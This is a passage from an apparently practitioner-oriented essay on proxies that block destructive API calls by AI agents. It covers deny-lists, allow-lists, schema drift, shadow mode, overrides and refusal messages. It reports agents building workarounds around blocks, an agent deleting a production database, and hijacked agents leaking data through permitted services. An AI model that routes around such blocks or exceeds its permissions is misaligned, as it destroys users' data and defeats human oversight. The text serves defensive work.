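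A fixed rule with a lookup is better for a short deny-list because it handles the preview example completely and the team can predict what it will do. A model could be useful for calls outside the list, where a mistake does less harm, but it should not be able to overrule a block on production.

### How a block affects the agent's work

A false positive does little damage if the agent can finish its task another way. Anthropic writes that in auto mode a wrong block usually leads to one retry, after which Claude finds an alternative. On AgentBouncer's tasks, the agent likewise completed about as many with the system as without it.

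Explaining a refusal can affect how many tasks agents complete. *LEANGUARD* (2026) describes a system that checks agents' calls against formal rules. Agents completed 72.7% of simulated tasks with no checks and 70.9% when each refusal came with an explanation, a difference small enough to be chance. When refusals came without an explanation, they completed 68.9%, a statistically significant drop. The effect varied between models, from a gain of 4.4 percentage points to a loss of 6.5.

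Blocking can even help an agent complete its task. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) found that simple fixed checks raised task success on one benchmark because they stopped the agent from silently corrupting data it needed later. Blocking a database deletion can help in the same way when the agent still needs the database.

Heavier restrictions make agents less successful at legitimate work. In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) tested 12 coding agents on 89 tasks under increasingly strict security policies. The strictest policy limited network traffic to 205 approved domains, made most of the file system read-only and removed administrator rights. Success fell by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points, depending on the agent, and costs rose by 16% to 167%. Part of the drop was unavoidable because the policy made seven tasks impossible, but success on the other 82 still fell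 from 72.5% to 65.1%. Agents rarely gave up early. Most of the additional failures were runs that ran out of time, and most of the rest ended with a wrong solution.

A deny-list would let through almost everything that this policy blocked, so these figures are not an estimate of its effect. The breakdown by task is more useful. On the 50 tasks where the benchmark's own solution still worked under the strictest policy, success hardly changed, from 73.8% to 71.8%. On the 32 tasks where the policy broke that solution but another one was possible, success fell from 70.3% to 54.5%. So a restriction mostly affects work that would normally use the blocked action. Blocking five destructive mutations should barely affect an agent that edits domains, but it could make an agent that cleans up previews useless.

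Davidovich and colleagues also found that nearly all of the cost increase on two of the tasks came from agents building a way around the block, for example by compiling a tool from source when they couldn't download it. Such workarounds are welcome when the agent needs a tool, but not when the proxy has blocked the deletion of a production volume. Retrying won't help in that case, and the agent might look for another way to delete the data. The refusal message should therefore state that a rule blocked the deletion, that nothing has changed, and that the agent should stop and ask a named person instead of trying another route.

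## What a deny-list leaves open

A proxy with a deny-list can parse a harmful call correctly and still forward it because no rule blocks it. The team may have left the operation off the list, or the provider may have changed its API since the team wrote the list. A permitted operation may do the same damage as a listed one, or many harmless calls may add up to a harmful result. These errors are harder to notice than false positives, which make somebody's job fail, because they leave nothing in the proxy's log of blocked calls.

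### Operations nobody listed

The five-entry list for Railway does not block several other kinds of deletion. According to Docs.rs, Railway's command-line tool also has mutations that delete variables, SSH keys and templates, destroy sandboxes and remove deployments. Most of these calls do little lasting harm, but deleting a variable is worse if it held a password that the team stored nowhere else.

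A short deny-list allows every mutation it doesn't name, whether the team judged it harmless or overlooked it. To close this gap, the team can review the whole schema once, mark each mutation as permitted or refused, and have the proxy refuse any unmarked mutation by default. In OpenShell, this means replacing the broad preset with an allow rule that lists the permitted root fields.

Reviewing each mutation before permitting it takes more work at the start than writing a five-entry deny-list, though most mutations need only a glance. Railway's command-line tool can search the live schema for mutations and print the arguments of each one, according to Railway's guide to the `api` command. The team can still misjudge an operation and permit something harmful, but it can no longer permit an operation because it didn't know the operation existed.

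### Operations the provider adds or changes

An API keeps changing after the team has reviewed it. GitHub's *GraphQL changelog for 2026* lists at least 14 new mutations between January and early June, two of which delete things. GitHub added nine more between 28 September and 5 November. A deny-list written in January would have let all 23 through.

An existing operation can also gain new capabilities. On 7 February, GitHub added an optional input called `agentAssignment` to several mutations, including the ones that create and update issues. The input has fields for a target repository and custom instructions, so a call that used to edit an issue can now apparently also assign work to an AI agent. The mutations kept their names, so a rule that matches only names would not detect the change.

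To catch such changes, the team can compare schemas:

1. Save a copy of the provider's schema next to the deny-list, under version control.
2. Fetch the current schema every day from a machine outside the sandbox. A hosted API can change without the customer installing anything, so waiting for a release announcement is risky.
3. Report every new mutation, argument, input field and permitted value, and every changed default.
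4. Report any deny-list entry that has disappeared from the schema. The provider may have replaced the operation with one under another name, and the old rule would then match nothing.
5. Keep refusing new mutations until somebody has marked them.

The reviews need not take long. GitHub's 14 mutations arrived on four separate days, ten of them on 12 March.

Ready-made comparison tools need some adjustment because they are designed to keep client programs from breaking. According to GraphQL's *Tooling and Automation for Governance*, the standard comparison function sorts changes into breaking, dangerous and safe. Removing a field is breaking, and adding an optional argument is dangerous. A new mutation counts as safe because it breaks no existing client. GraphQL Inspector, a popular comparison tool, fails a check only when it finds a breaking change, although The Guild documents rules for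 customising it. A team maintaining a deny-list needs a rule that flags every new mutation, such as `projectErase`.

Comparing schemas can't reveal a change in what the server does. When Railway gave `volumeDelete` a 48-hour undo, the operation became safer, but its name and arguments stayed the same. A provider could also shorten an undo period without changing the schema. *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (2026) describes the same problem in agents' tools, where a call can remain valid while a new release changes where it sends data or what it alters. Its proposed defence is to examine the code that handles each call. A provider could do this, but its customers can't see that code, so they have to read the changelog and occasionally repeat the deletion test on a throwaway project.

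### SchemaCaps and the drift of agent tools

The best measurements of this kind of drift come from MCP servers, the programs that offer tools to agents. *SchemaCaps* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) examines what happens to a user's approval of a tool when the tool's input schema changes. One example is Desktop Commander, a server that runs commands on the user's computer. In version 0.1.34, its command tool accepted a command and a time limit. Version 0.1.35 also let the agent choose the shell, the program that interprets the command. Old calls still worked, but an approval given with one shell in mind now covered any shell.

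Ameur and colleagues separate two properties of a schema change. Write [S] for the set of calls that the old schema accepts and [S′] for the set that the new one accepts. The change is backward compatible if

[S] ⊆ [S′]

so that every old call remains valid. Let K be the arguments that carry authority, meaning those that decide what a call acts on, where data goes or how the action runs. Write π_K[S] for the combinations of values that these arguments can take in accepted calls. The change is non-amplifying if

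π_K[S′] ⊆ π_K[S]

so that the new schema allows no new values for those arguments. The two conditions point in opposite directions, which is why a compatibility check is a poor test of authority. A new optional argument passes the first condition and can fail the second.

The SchemaCaps rule keeps an approval in force only when it can establish the second condition. Otherwise it suspends the tool and asks the user for approval again. By default it treats every argument as carrying authority.

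Ameur and colleagues measured how often tools start accepting a wider range of inputs by installing 604 releases of 39 public MCP servers, published between January 2025 and September 2026, and comparing successive releases. They found 1,197 changes to the input schemas of existing tools. Of these, 580 were backward compatible, and 412 of those 580 widened at least one argument or allowed undeclared arguments.

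Many of the 412 changes were trivial, such as a new option for the number of results. To find the ones that mattered, two of the researchers separately judged whether arguments carried authority, and a third settled disagreements. At least 76 changes added or widened such an argument. Most of the serious cases were in a few packages. A simpler count based on argument names flagged 84 changes from only six servers, with 62 of them in two packages.

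The study also compared how often different rules would interrupt the user about existing tools:

| Rule | Requests for a new approval | Compatible widenings accepted silently |
|---|---|---|
| Ask only if old calls may break | 617 | 412 |
| Ask after any change to the input schema | 1,197 | 0 |
| Ask after any change to the tool's definition, including its description | 2,004 | 0 |
| SchemaCaps | 645 | 0 |

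SchemaCaps interrupts the user about as often as the compatibility rule, but for different changes. Ameur and colleagues did not measure how many of the 645 approval requests a user would find unnecessary, and they acknowledge that so many could lead people to approve without looking. They also examined eight existing products, and none of the six whose behaviour they could determine required a new approval when a tool's schema widened.

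The same problem occurs in cloud APIs. GraphQL schemas also gain optional inputs while old calls keep working, as GitHub's `agentAssignment` shows. A proxy that matches names misses these changes, just as an MCP client does when it stores approvals by tool name. Besides changing existing tools, the releases in the study added 907 new ones. Every rule in the table would require approval for those, whereas a deny-list would let the equivalent new mutations through.

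The rates don't apply here because Ameur and colleagues sampled only official and widely downloaded packages that run on the user's own machine. They state that their results don't extend to servers reached over HTTP or to other ecosystems. A cloud provider with many paying customers may change its API more cautiously than the author of a small package. The SchemaCaps rule would also need rewriting for GraphQL, because it compares schemas in a different format. Even then, it couldn't detect new behaviour behind an unchanged schema, which no rule detected in the researchers' demonstration.

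### Other operations with the same effect

A deny-list blocks only the operations it lists, but an API often has several ways to destroy the same data. On Railway, wiping a volume empties it without deleting it, and the 48-hour undo doesn't apply. Railway told muckenhammer-create there was "no path forward" after a wipe.

An update can also contain a deletion. On 12 March, GitHub added a mutation that deletes the value of an issue's custom field, along with an update input type that has a true-or-false entry called `delete`. A rule that blocks the delete mutation would probably still allow deletion through an update. OpenShell's standard rules don't examine arguments, so they can't prevent this without blocking the whole update.

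Railway's staged changes, which a single commit applies together, are a broader case. The company's command-line tool has files for creating and updating storage buckets but none for deleting them, yet a staged change can delete one. Point-in-time recovery keeps an archive from which a customer can restore a database to a chosen moment. Railway's *point in time recovery* describes what happens when the customer switches this feature off for an ordinary single-server database: Railway stages a change that also deletes the archive's bucket. The customer can remove that step before deploying.

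An agent that can deploy code has a more general way around a deny-list, because that code may be able to reach the database. No list of API operations covers this, since the deployment request looks like any other and the damage happens inside the provider's network.

A team can find some of the unblocked calls that have the same effect as blocked ones by starting from the data instead of the operations. For each valuable database, it lists the calls that could delete, empty, overwrite or expire the data or its backups. It can then add the ones the agent doesn't need to the deny-list. The agent will need some of the others for ordinary work, and blocking them would disrupt that work too much.

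Alerts are useful for calls the deny-list doesn't block, especially those that do no immediate harm but would make a later loss permanent. A team should know when somebody shortens backup retention, changes the backup schedule, disables point-in-time recovery or turns off deletion protection. The proxy can send an alert when it forwards such a call. Reading the settings from the provider every hour and comparing them with the previous hour's is more reliable, because it also catches changes made from the dashboard or another machine. Railway documents API calls that list a volume's backups and backup schedules, which would be enough for a basic version of this check.

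An alert helps only if a person can act before the loss becomes final. It should go to somebody on call through a channel the agent can't edit. Railway's API can also lock a backup so it doesn't expire, which would give the team more time. Railway doesn't document that a lock prevents deliberate deletion, so the deny-list should still block backup deletion.

### Harm that builds up over many calls

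Some damage builds up over many calls that each do little harm. An agent deleted or archived hundreds of emails in the Meta researcher's Gmail, though losing any one of them would hardly have mattered. An agent could also delete customer records one at a time, or restart a service so often that it is never available.

The remedy is a rate limit, which caps how often the agent can perform an operation. PolicyLayer's *Railway MCP Server* advertises a product that checks agents' tool calls, and its sample policy limits one write operation to 30 calls an hour. PolicyLayer says this is to stop agents caught in loops from making bulk changes.

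A limit of 30 calls an hour still allows 720 a day, so an agent that deletes one record per call could delete 720 records before anyone looked. The limit mainly slows the damage. It works better if the proxy also adds a daily cap and alerts somebody when the agent reaches the hourly limit. The team should base both limits on the agent's normal use. For example, an agent that usually removes 40 preview environments a day might have a daily cap of 60.

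A proxy that limits how many calls an agent can make per hour should count GraphQL root fields instead of requests, because one request can contain many root fields. If several agents work for the same team, the proxy should also keep a shared total, since ten agents with separate limits of 30 calls an hour could make 300 between them.

The size of a tool call can be a warning sign, as can the frequency of calls. *Egress Control for AI Agents*, a guide for practitioners, suggests stopping a call that carries 200 kilobytes when it normally carries 200 characters. The agent might be overwriting far more than intended or sending out private data.

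### Mistaken agents and determined adversaries

How much these gaps matter depends on what the team is defending against. An agent that mistakes a deletion for part of its job uses the most obvious call to carry it out. It has no reason to evade the deny-list and may have no information about it. The PocketOS agent fits this description.

A deny-list of five entries would only slightly slow an adversary who is trying to cause damage, because the adversary can try other operations until one works that the team forgot to block. The adversary might be an outsider who plants instructions in a web page or bug report that the agent reads, an attack known as prompt injection. The list would do nothing to prevent theft, because an agent can leak data without deleting any. *Egress Control for AI Agents* points out that a hijacked agent can put stolen data in a comment or support ticket on a service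 that the team already permits.

An agent with no hostile aim may still treat a refusal as a technical obstacle and look for another route, much as the coding agents that Davidovich and colleagues tested built tools they couldn't download. Abdelwahab has the impression that a person who notices a mistake stops and asks for help, while an agent tends to keep going and can make things worse. He hasn't measured this, but it is a good reason to alert a person after the first block, before the agent tries several other routes.

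A deny-list guards reasonably well against obvious mistakes but offers little protection against repeated attempts to get around it. An agent that reads text from strangers and has access to production needs tighter limits.

### The argument for an allow-list

An allow-list reverses the default. The argument for using one for all of an agent's operations has four premises:

1. Nobody can reliably name every harmful operation in a large API.
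2. The provider keeps adding operations, and a deny-list permits each new one until somebody reacts.
3. A gap in a deny-list can cost the team its data, whereas a gap in an allow-list costs an interruption that somebody can end by adding an entry.
4. The team can list the operations that the agent needs, and the dangerous ones are not among them.

If all four hold, refusing by default is the better choice. The first two are well supported for any API with hundreds of operations. AWS treats the second as an advantage of deny-lists in its documentation of service control policies (SCPs), which limit what the accounts in an organisation can do. *Strategies for using SCPs* notes that deny statements need less maintenance because customers don't have to update them when AWS adds a service. They need no update because the deny-list already permits the new service. Under an allow-list, a new service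 stays unavailable until the customer adds it, as *SCP evaluation* explains.

The third premise is usually true. An exception is when the allow-list omits the operation for rolling back a bad deployment, so an outage lasts longer while the agent waits for a person. A longer outage is still less harmful than losing the only copy of a database.

Most of the disagreement is over the fourth premise. The usual objection is that an agent decides what to do as it goes, so its needs are too varied to list in advance. *Egress Control for AI Agents* agrees that nobody can predict all of an agent's destinations, and concludes from this that the team should list what the agent may reach. Such a list will be incomplete, and an incomplete allow-list fails by interrupting somebody, so the inference works only with the third premise. The guide also proposes building the list from the agent's observed traffic,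 which supplies most of the entries without guesswork.

An allow-list built from observed traffic will miss rare operations. An agent that handles incidents, for example, may need an operation that never appeared in a month of ordinary traffic. This objection to allow-lists is strong for an agent with open-ended work but weak for one that repeats the same job. In both cases, if the agent needs an operation that can also do great harm, such as Railway's commit of staged changes, the allow-list will include it.

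### Combining the two lists

The usual compromise is to allow-list hosts and deny-list operations on those hosts. An agent that manages infrastructure typically calls only a handful of services, and new ones are rare enough for someone to review. Each service has far more operations, and the ones the agent needs vary more from task to task.

OpenShell encourages teams to combine an allow-list of hosts with deny rules for requests to those hosts. According to NVIDIA's *OpenShell Security Best Practices*, it refuses every host that its policy doesn't list and shows the refused request to an operator, who can approve it. The approval lasts until somebody destroys the sandbox, so a hurried approval can outlast the task that prompted it. *Egress Control for AI Agents* recommends keeping the list of hosts under version control, so that a colleague reviews each addition, and letting agents reach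 package registries only while building software.

Combining the deny-list with a list of approved hosts stops an agent from contacting a provider that nobody has reviewed, but the deny-list's gaps all remain on the approved hosts. The combination also works poorly for some agents, such as one that does research on the open web and can't work from a fixed list of sites.

A full allow-list of mutations is feasible when the agent's job is narrow and someone is available to approve additions. In the PocketOS case, for example, an agent that manages domains on Railway needs only the two mutations that add and remove them, perhaps one that updates them, and a few queries. Such a list would have blocked the deletion even if its author didn't know `volumeDelete` existed.

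An allow-list can be short enough to manage even for broader jobs. Railway's whole command-line tool has 44 mutation files, so an agent that works only through that tool needs at most about 44 entries, and fewer once the team removes the destructive ones. A team with several agents can also give each its own list, with a strict allow-list for the agent that touches production and a deny-list for the agent that works on disposable test projects.

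## Moving from shadow mode to enforcement

The first version of a deny-list or allow-list will probably contain mistakes, and each one can stop somebody's work once the proxy starts blocking calls. Teams therefore usually run new rules in shadow mode first. In this mode, the proxy checks every call and logs the ones it would block in enforce mode, but lets them all through.

Shadow mode is risky for irreversible calls because the proxy forwards them like any other call. If PocketOS had run a proxy with a `volumeDelete` rule in shadow mode, the proxy would have logged the deletion, but PocketOS would still have lost its database. A team therefore has to decide which rules to enforce immediately, which to test first, and how long to test them.

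### Shadow mode in existing products

Envoy is an open-source proxy that companies run in front of their services. According to Envoy's *Role Based Access Control (RBAC) Filter*, a team can test new rules in shadow mode without affecting real users. A counter called `shadow_denied` records how many requests the rules would have refused, and Envoy can keep a separate count for each rule. The filter checks only a request's headers and connection details, such as the IP address, so it couldn't detect a `volumeDelete` in a GraphQL body.

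AWS WAF, Amazon's firewall for websites, checks incoming requests. A rule set to Count records a match without changing what happens to the request. AWS warns that rules in Count mode generally match more requests than they will in production. A request that matches a counting rule can also match later rules, which it would never reach if the first rule blocked it.

The number of hits in an agent's shadow log can differ from the number of calls the proxy would block under enforcement, because a block can change what the agent does next. A cleanup job that would have stopped at the first refusal keeps going in shadow mode and may log 20 hits. An agent may also retry a blocked call several times, so one hit in shadow mode can become five blocks under enforcement. Counting the jobs a rule would have interrupted is therefore more useful than counting individual calls.

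Websites have a shadow mode for Content Security Policy (CSP), a list of the sources from which a browser may load a page's scripts, images and other content. If a site sends its policy in the `Content-Security-Policy-Report-Only` header, the browser reports violations but blocks nothing. MDN's *Content-Security-Policy-Report-Only header* notes that the policy must specify where to send the reports, or the header has no effect. A site can also send the regular `Content-Security-Policy` header alongside it to enforce one policy while testing a stricter one.

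OpenShell's shadow mode is the `audit` value of its `enforcement` setting. NVIDIA lists this setting as applying to a destination, like the host and port, not to individual rules. Railway receives every API call at the same address, so a team apparently can't block `volumeDelete` while only logging `serviceDelete`. The team could instead enforce the rules for that destination, leave `serviceDelete` off the deny-list, and log it with its own filter.

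### Rules that never leave monitoring

Many sites that start in shadow mode never move to enforcement. *Complex Security Policy?* (Roth, Barron and colleagues, 2020) used the Internet Archive to follow 10,000 popular websites from 2012 to 2018. Of the 449 sites that tested restrictions on content in report-only mode, 251 (56%) never enforced any. Other sites kept updating their lists of permitted sources for months before giving up.

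Roth and colleagues suspect that the complexity of CSP deterred these sites. A policy has to cover every outside source a site uses, and those sources change. A deny-list with five entries is much simpler, so 56% is probably too pessimistic for such a list.

Most of the sites that did enforce a policy never tested it in report-only mode first. This still seems common. *Top 1 Million Analysis June 2026* (Helme, 2026) found 170,057 sites that enforced a policy and only 9,979 that sent a report-only one. Helme runs a service that collects the reports these policies generate, so he has a stake in the subject, but anyone can repeat the count.

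The numbers are larger for email. Domain owners publish DMARC records to tell mail providers what to do with messages that fail authentication. An owner who sets `p=none` asks providers to do nothing but can still receive reports. Helme found that 51.4% of the 398,597 sites with a DMARC record used this setting. In *Two Providers, a Stubborn Plateau and a Very Long Tail*, Berezin (2026) counted 458,467 records in July and found that only 46.9% fully enforced their policy, a slightly smaller share than 30 days earlier. Chenard (2026) reported a higher share, 64.0%, in *What 99,300 Domains Reveal About Email Authentication and DNS Resilience*. Chenard, who runs a company that sells help with DMARC, looked only at the 100,000 most popular domains, which may explain the difference.

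These surveys are snapshots, so some of the domains may have only just started monitoring. But Berezin also found that about 90,700 domains, a fifth of those with a record, had published the same minimal text, `v=DMARC1; p=none`, with no address for reports, so their owners can't learn anything from the monitoring. Berezin connects this to rules that Google and Yahoo introduced in 2024, which required bulk senders to have a DMARC record but not to enforce it. A company's security checklist could have the same effect on agent proxies if it requires only that a proxy exist.

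No comparable count seems to exist for agent proxies. The sensible precaution is to give every shadow rule an owner and a date by which the owner must enforce, change or remove it.

### Blocking a few operations from the first day

In the comment thread where the practitioner proposed the proxy as a stopgap, another developer asked whether a team should start by logging the deny-list's hits for a while, or block destructive calls immediately and let people override the block. The developer worried about ending up with a proxy that nobody trusted.

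The practitioner recommended using both modes at once:

1. Block the three or four irreversible mutations from the first day. The list should be short enough to defend in a casual conversation.
2. Run all the other rules in shadow mode.
3. Review the hits every week, and add operations to the blocking list when the data supports it.

The five-entry list for Railway is close to this size. The practitioner gave no results and no example of a team that had followed the plan, so the only support for it is the practitioner's reasoning.

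Amazon's advice for its firewall is more cautious. AWS's *Operationalizing* recommends starting every rule in Count mode and collecting production logs, ideally for one to two weeks. Logs from test systems alone are not enough because they lack the variety of real traffic. The customer then turns on blocking, starting with the rules least likely to affect legitimate requests. In separate guidance, AWS advises switching one rule at a time to blocking and watching it for 24 to 72 hours. If the rule blocks legitimate traffic, the customer returns it to Count mode and writes an exception. The customer continues monitoring for at least two weeks after switching the last rule.

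Part of the difference comes from the rules themselves. Amazon's ready-made firewall rules describe general patterns, and a customer can't easily predict what they will match. One blocks any request with a body over 8 KB, which would constantly interfere with a document upload page. A rule against `volumeDelete` matches one named operation, so the team can search its own scripts for it. If the search finds nothing, Amazon's approach would also enforce the rule among the first. The remaining disagreement is over whether to wait a week or two before enforcing it.

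In the weekly review, someone marks each hit as legitimate or mistaken. *Egress Control for AI Agents* recommends logging the time, agent, destination, decision, matching rule, body hash and body size for every request. It advises against storing whole bodies by default, because they can contain customer data. For a GraphQL mutation, the reviewer also needs the root fields and the environment of whatever the call would delete. The proxy can log these without keeping the rest of the body.

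A rule that keeps matching legitimate work needs a narrower condition. But frequent hits alone don't show that an operation is harmless. Silverlock points out that an attacker can repeat a forbidden action until it looks routine. Some rules, such as one on Railway's commit of staged changes, can stay in shadow mode permanently as alerts.

### When blocking at once is worth it

A simple calculation can help a team decide whether to skip shadow mode for a rule. Blocking at once is the better choice when

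p × L > f × c

Here p is the chance per day that the agent makes a destructive call the rule would stop, and L is the loss from that call. The number of legitimate calls the rule would block per day is f, and c is the average cost of each block.

As an illustration, suppose p is 0.001 a day, or about one bad call every three years, and L is $200,000. The expected loss from not blocking is then $200 a day. Suppose also that each wrongly blocked call costs $15 of somebody's time.

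| Legitimate calls blocked per day | Daily cost of these blocks | Better choice when p × L is $200 | Blocking breaks even at one bad call every |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $7.50 | Block at once | 73 years |
| 13.3 | $200 | Either | 2.7 years |
| 40 | $600 | Don't block yet | 11 months |

A team can't measure p from a few weeks of its own logs, and no published estimate seems to exist. The last column shows when the lack of an estimate matters. If the rule blocks one legitimate call every two days, blocking is worthwhile even if a disaster would otherwise happen only once in 73 years, so the team doesn't need a good estimate. If it blocks 40 a day, the decision depends on whether the team expects a bad call twice a year or once every two years.

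The length of the planned shadow period doesn't affect the comparison because it multiplies both sides equally. Over two weeks, the team would compare an expected loss of $2,800 with $105 of interruptions at the lower rate.

A team that starts blocking immediately can also correct a mistake sooner. If the team expects one block every two days and gets 40 on the first day, it can switch the rule to shadow mode that evening, after losing about $600. OpenShell makes this easy because operators can change network rules without restarting the sandbox. A team that waits two weeks before blocking accepts a 1.4% chance of losing $200,000.

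If most of the 40 blocked calls delete preview environments, limiting the rule to production would bring f close to zero, and blocking would clearly be the better choice.

The formula doesn't capture everything. A loss that would close the company is worse than its dollar value suggests, which favours blocking. An average cost of $15 can also include a rare block that is far more expensive, such as one that delays a repair during an outage. And if a new rule breaks several people's jobs on its first day, they may switch off the whole proxy, including the rules that were working. This is a good reason to start with only a few rules.

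### What a quiet shadow period proves

Suppose the agent makes 7,000 legitimate calls during a shadow period and the rule matches none of them. The true false-positive rate could still be above zero, because the team may have been lucky. If the rate is q and the calls are independent, the chance of seeing no false positives in n calls is

(1 − q)ⁿ

This probability falls to 5% when q is about 3/n. For 7,000 calls, 3/n is about 0.04%, the upper end of a 95% confidence interval for q. If the true rate were higher, a run with no blocks would happen less than one time in 20. If the agent makes 500 calls a day, that limit is about 0.2 blocks a day, or three every two weeks.

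At 500 calls a day, the team needs 14 days to collect 7,000 calls. An agent that made 5,000 calls a day would make 70,000 in that time, and the limit on its false-positive rate would be ten times lower. Because it would also make ten times as many calls each day, the limit on false blocks per day would still be about 0.2. A team can calculate this daily limit without counting calls by dividing three by the number of days without a false positive. It would need about three months without a false positive to show that a rule will block less than one legitimate call a month.

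With the illustrative costs, blocking breaks even at 13.3 legitimate blocks a day. Five or six quiet hours would be enough to bring the limit below that rate. This would be a strong argument for very short shadow periods if the calls were independent.

This assumption fails for rare jobs. Suppose a cleanup job deletes old volumes on the first of each month, and the shadow period runs from the 5th to the 19th. The log will be empty however many calls the agent makes, but the rule will block the job on the next 1st. A two-week period chosen at random has about a 46% chance of including a monthly job, 15% for a quarterly job and 4% for an annual one.

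Repetitive calls cause a related problem. If all 7,000 came from 14 nightly runs of the same script, the team has closer to 14 observations than 7,000. Even if none of those runs produced a false positive, false positives could still occur in about one run in five.

Emergency work is even harder to observe, because it has no schedule. During an outage, an agent may need an operation it hasn't used for a year. Silverlock similarly notes that an unused permission may cover a rare recovery path.

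Extending the shadow period helps only a little with jobs that run rarely. The team can cover these sooner by listing the monthly, quarterly and emergency procedures and running each on a throwaway project with the proxy in shadow mode. The team should repeat this after changing the agent's model, since a new model may do the same job with different calls.

An empty log doesn't prove that the rule works. If somebody mistypes the operation name in the rule as `volumesDelete`, the rule will match nothing. To check, the team can create an empty volume, have the agent delete it in shadow mode, and look for the entry in the log. After turning on enforcement, the team should repeat the test with another empty volume and confirm that the volume still exists.

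### Using the same code to test and to block

Shadow results are reliable only if they come from the code that will later do the blocking. Agent Assembly's *Enforce an egress policy* documents a case where they come from different code. Agent Assembly restricts which hosts an agent can reach. Before enforcing a policy, a user can run a simulator that replays recorded requests and reports which ones the policy would refuse.

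In the manual's example, the policy allows `api.openai.com` and `*.githubusercontent.com`, and the recording contains three requests. The simulator allows the first, to OpenAI, and refuses the second, to a fictional attacker's site. It also refuses the third, to `raw.githubusercontent.com`, because it compares host names as exact strings. The live proxy supports wildcards and would allow that request. Agent Assembly warns users about this difference and tells them to check such refusals against the live proxy.

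This mismatch would only waste some time, because a team might write an exception for a block that would never happen. The opposite mismatch could leave the team unprotected. If a simulator could expand GraphQL fragments but the live proxy couldn't, the simulator would report a `volumeDelete` inside a fragment as blocked, but the proxy would forward the same request to Railway.

In a well-built shadow mode, the two modes share all their code except the last step:

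```
decision = judge(request)
log(request, decision)
if decision.block and decision.rule.mode == "enforce":
    refuse(request)
else:
    forward(request)
```

The `judge` function includes the parser, the deny-list and any lookup of the target's environment. Changing any of these can alter the results, so the team should repeat its tests after upgrading the proxy. Replaying last month's calls is still a quick way to try a new rule, as long as the replay uses the same `judge` function.

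Shadow mode never runs the `refuse` step, so the second test, with an empty volume, exercises that step and lets the team see how the agent reacts to a refusal.

### Letting one blocked call through

Some blocked calls will be legitimate, so the team needs an override procedure that lets a person allow a single blocked call. In the practitioner's experience, people lose trust in a proxy mainly because the override is slow, and less because of the deny-list. They find a way around the proxy if they have to page the security team, but use the override if they can get approval in a chat channel in under a minute.

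The simplest override is for a person to do the operation in the provider's dashboard. This is also a safer way to delete a project on Railway, because the 48-hour undo apparently applies only to dashboard deletions. A small team that needs one override a month may not need to build anything else.

A team that needs overrides more often could build a procedure like this:

1. The proxy blocks the call, saves the exact request and gives it a reference number.
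2. It looks up the target and sends a message to a person. The message contains the operation, the target's name and environment, and the task the agent was doing.
3. The person approves or rejects the request with a login that the agent can't use.
4. If the person approves, the proxy checks the target's environment again and sends the saved request to the provider.
5. The proxy logs the result and deletes the approval, so that nobody can use it twice.

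The approval should cover only the saved request. If it covered every `volumeDelete` for the next ten minutes, the agent could get approval to remove an old test volume and then delete the production one. This could happen by honest mistake, as when the Railway customer deleted the wrong one of two volumes. Silverlock likewise advises executing the same frozen request that somebody authorized. If the agent changes the volume's identifier, it has to ask for approval again.

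An approval should also expire, perhaps after ten minutes. A test volume approved for deletion may hold production data a week later, and deleting it would then be a mistake. The repeated lookup in the fourth step catches some of these changes, but not all.

Without the lookup in the second step, an approver would see only `volumeDelete` and a long identifier, as in the PocketOS request, and could easily approve the deletion of a production volume.

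Silverlock warns that asking a person to approve every step leads to fatigue and reflexive clicking, but gives no measurements. The best protection is to ask rarely. An approver can take the time to read one request every two days, but probably won't do that for 40 a day. For an operation on the production database, the team could also require the approver to type the volume's name, which adds a few seconds and makes an automatic click less likely.

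The speed of overrides also affects whether each rule is worth enforcing. With the illustrative numbers, a rule that wrongly blocks 40 calls a day would be worthwhile only if each block cost less than $5, and even a one-minute approval could cost more than that by interrupting someone's work. At one wrongly blocked call every two days, each could cost up to $400. The rule would then be worthwhile by this calculation even with a slow override, but people might still bypass the proxy.

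The log should record who approved each call, when, and what the provider returned. The proxy should write the log and store it where the agent can't change it. At the weekly review, the team can look for patterns in the approvals. If people have approved the same kind of call 30 times and never rejected one, either the rule is too broad or they have stopped reading the requests.

### The message the agent receives

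When the proxy blocks a call, it should send the agent an explanation. An agent could mistake a bare "403 Forbidden" for a problem with its token and search for another, as the PocketOS agent did after a credential mismatch. Envoy includes the name of the rule that blocked a request in its response details, so operators can distinguish its refusals from those of the server behind it. The agent needs similar information in the response itself.

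For the request that combined a domain change with `volumeDelete`, the response could look like this:

```
HTTP/1.1 403 Forbidden
Content-Type: application/json

{
  "error": "blocked_by_team_policy",
  "rule": "railway-volume-delete",
  "reference": "r-4821",
  "message": "The team's proxy blocked this request because it
    contains volumeDelete. This is not a token or network error.
    Railway did not receive the request, so nothing has changed.
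    Do not retry the deletion or try to delete the volume another
    way. Stop and ask the on-call engineer, quoting r-4821. You may
    resend customDomainDelete in a separate request."
}
```

(A real response would put the message on one line, since JSON doesn't allow line breaks inside a string.)

The statement that nothing has changed also covers the domain change, so it signals that the agent has to resend that change. The last sentence lets the agent continue with the harmless part of its work. The proxy should include such a sentence only if its rules would allow the remaining operation.

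The message should not contain a command or link that the agent could use to approve its own request. The team should also check that the agent can see the message, since a command-line tool that prints only "request failed" would hide the explanation.

An agent can ignore this message and try an operation that isn't on the list, so the proxy should alert the on-call engineer as soon as it blocks the call. The proxy could also suspend all of the agent's mutations until the engineer replies, which would interrupt more legitimate work but leave the agent no time to look for another way to delete the volume.

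## Choosing between the proxy and scoped tokens

A proxy needs a sandbox, a parser, an up-to-date list of destructive calls and somebody to answer override requests. If the provider offers a token that lets the agent do its job but not delete anything important, a team can get much of the same protection by filling in a form to create one. Several large providers offer such tokens, but Railway mostly doesn't, and even a well-scoped token allows some destructive actions that a proxy would block.

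### Objects, operations and lifetime

A token's scope has three axes: the objects it can act on, the operations it can perform on them, and its lifetime. The provider should accept a call only if

object ∈ O, operation ∈ P and time < T

where O is the set of objects the token covers, P is the set of operations it permits, and T is the moment it expires. For PocketOS's domain work, O could have been the domains of the live services, P could have been `customDomainCreate` and `customDomainDelete`, and T could have been the end of the afternoon.

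Limiting a token in one way does not limit it in others. A token restricted to one production environment can still delete that environment's volume. So can a token that expires in an hour, because the deletion can take nine seconds. Short lifetimes do help with forgotten tokens. If Crane's token had expired when he finished with his domains, the agent could not have used it.

Some products try to narrow all three axes for each request. HashiCorp, whose Vault software stores secrets, describes a design in which an agent's action must fall within the permissions of the person it works for, the agent's own permissions, a fixed ceiling, and a list of details written into a temporary token. Only selected customers could use it when it was announced. HashiCorp's example lets an agent read one secret in Vault. If that secret is a Railway account token, Vault controls who can fetch it and when,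 but Railway will still accept it for any operation.
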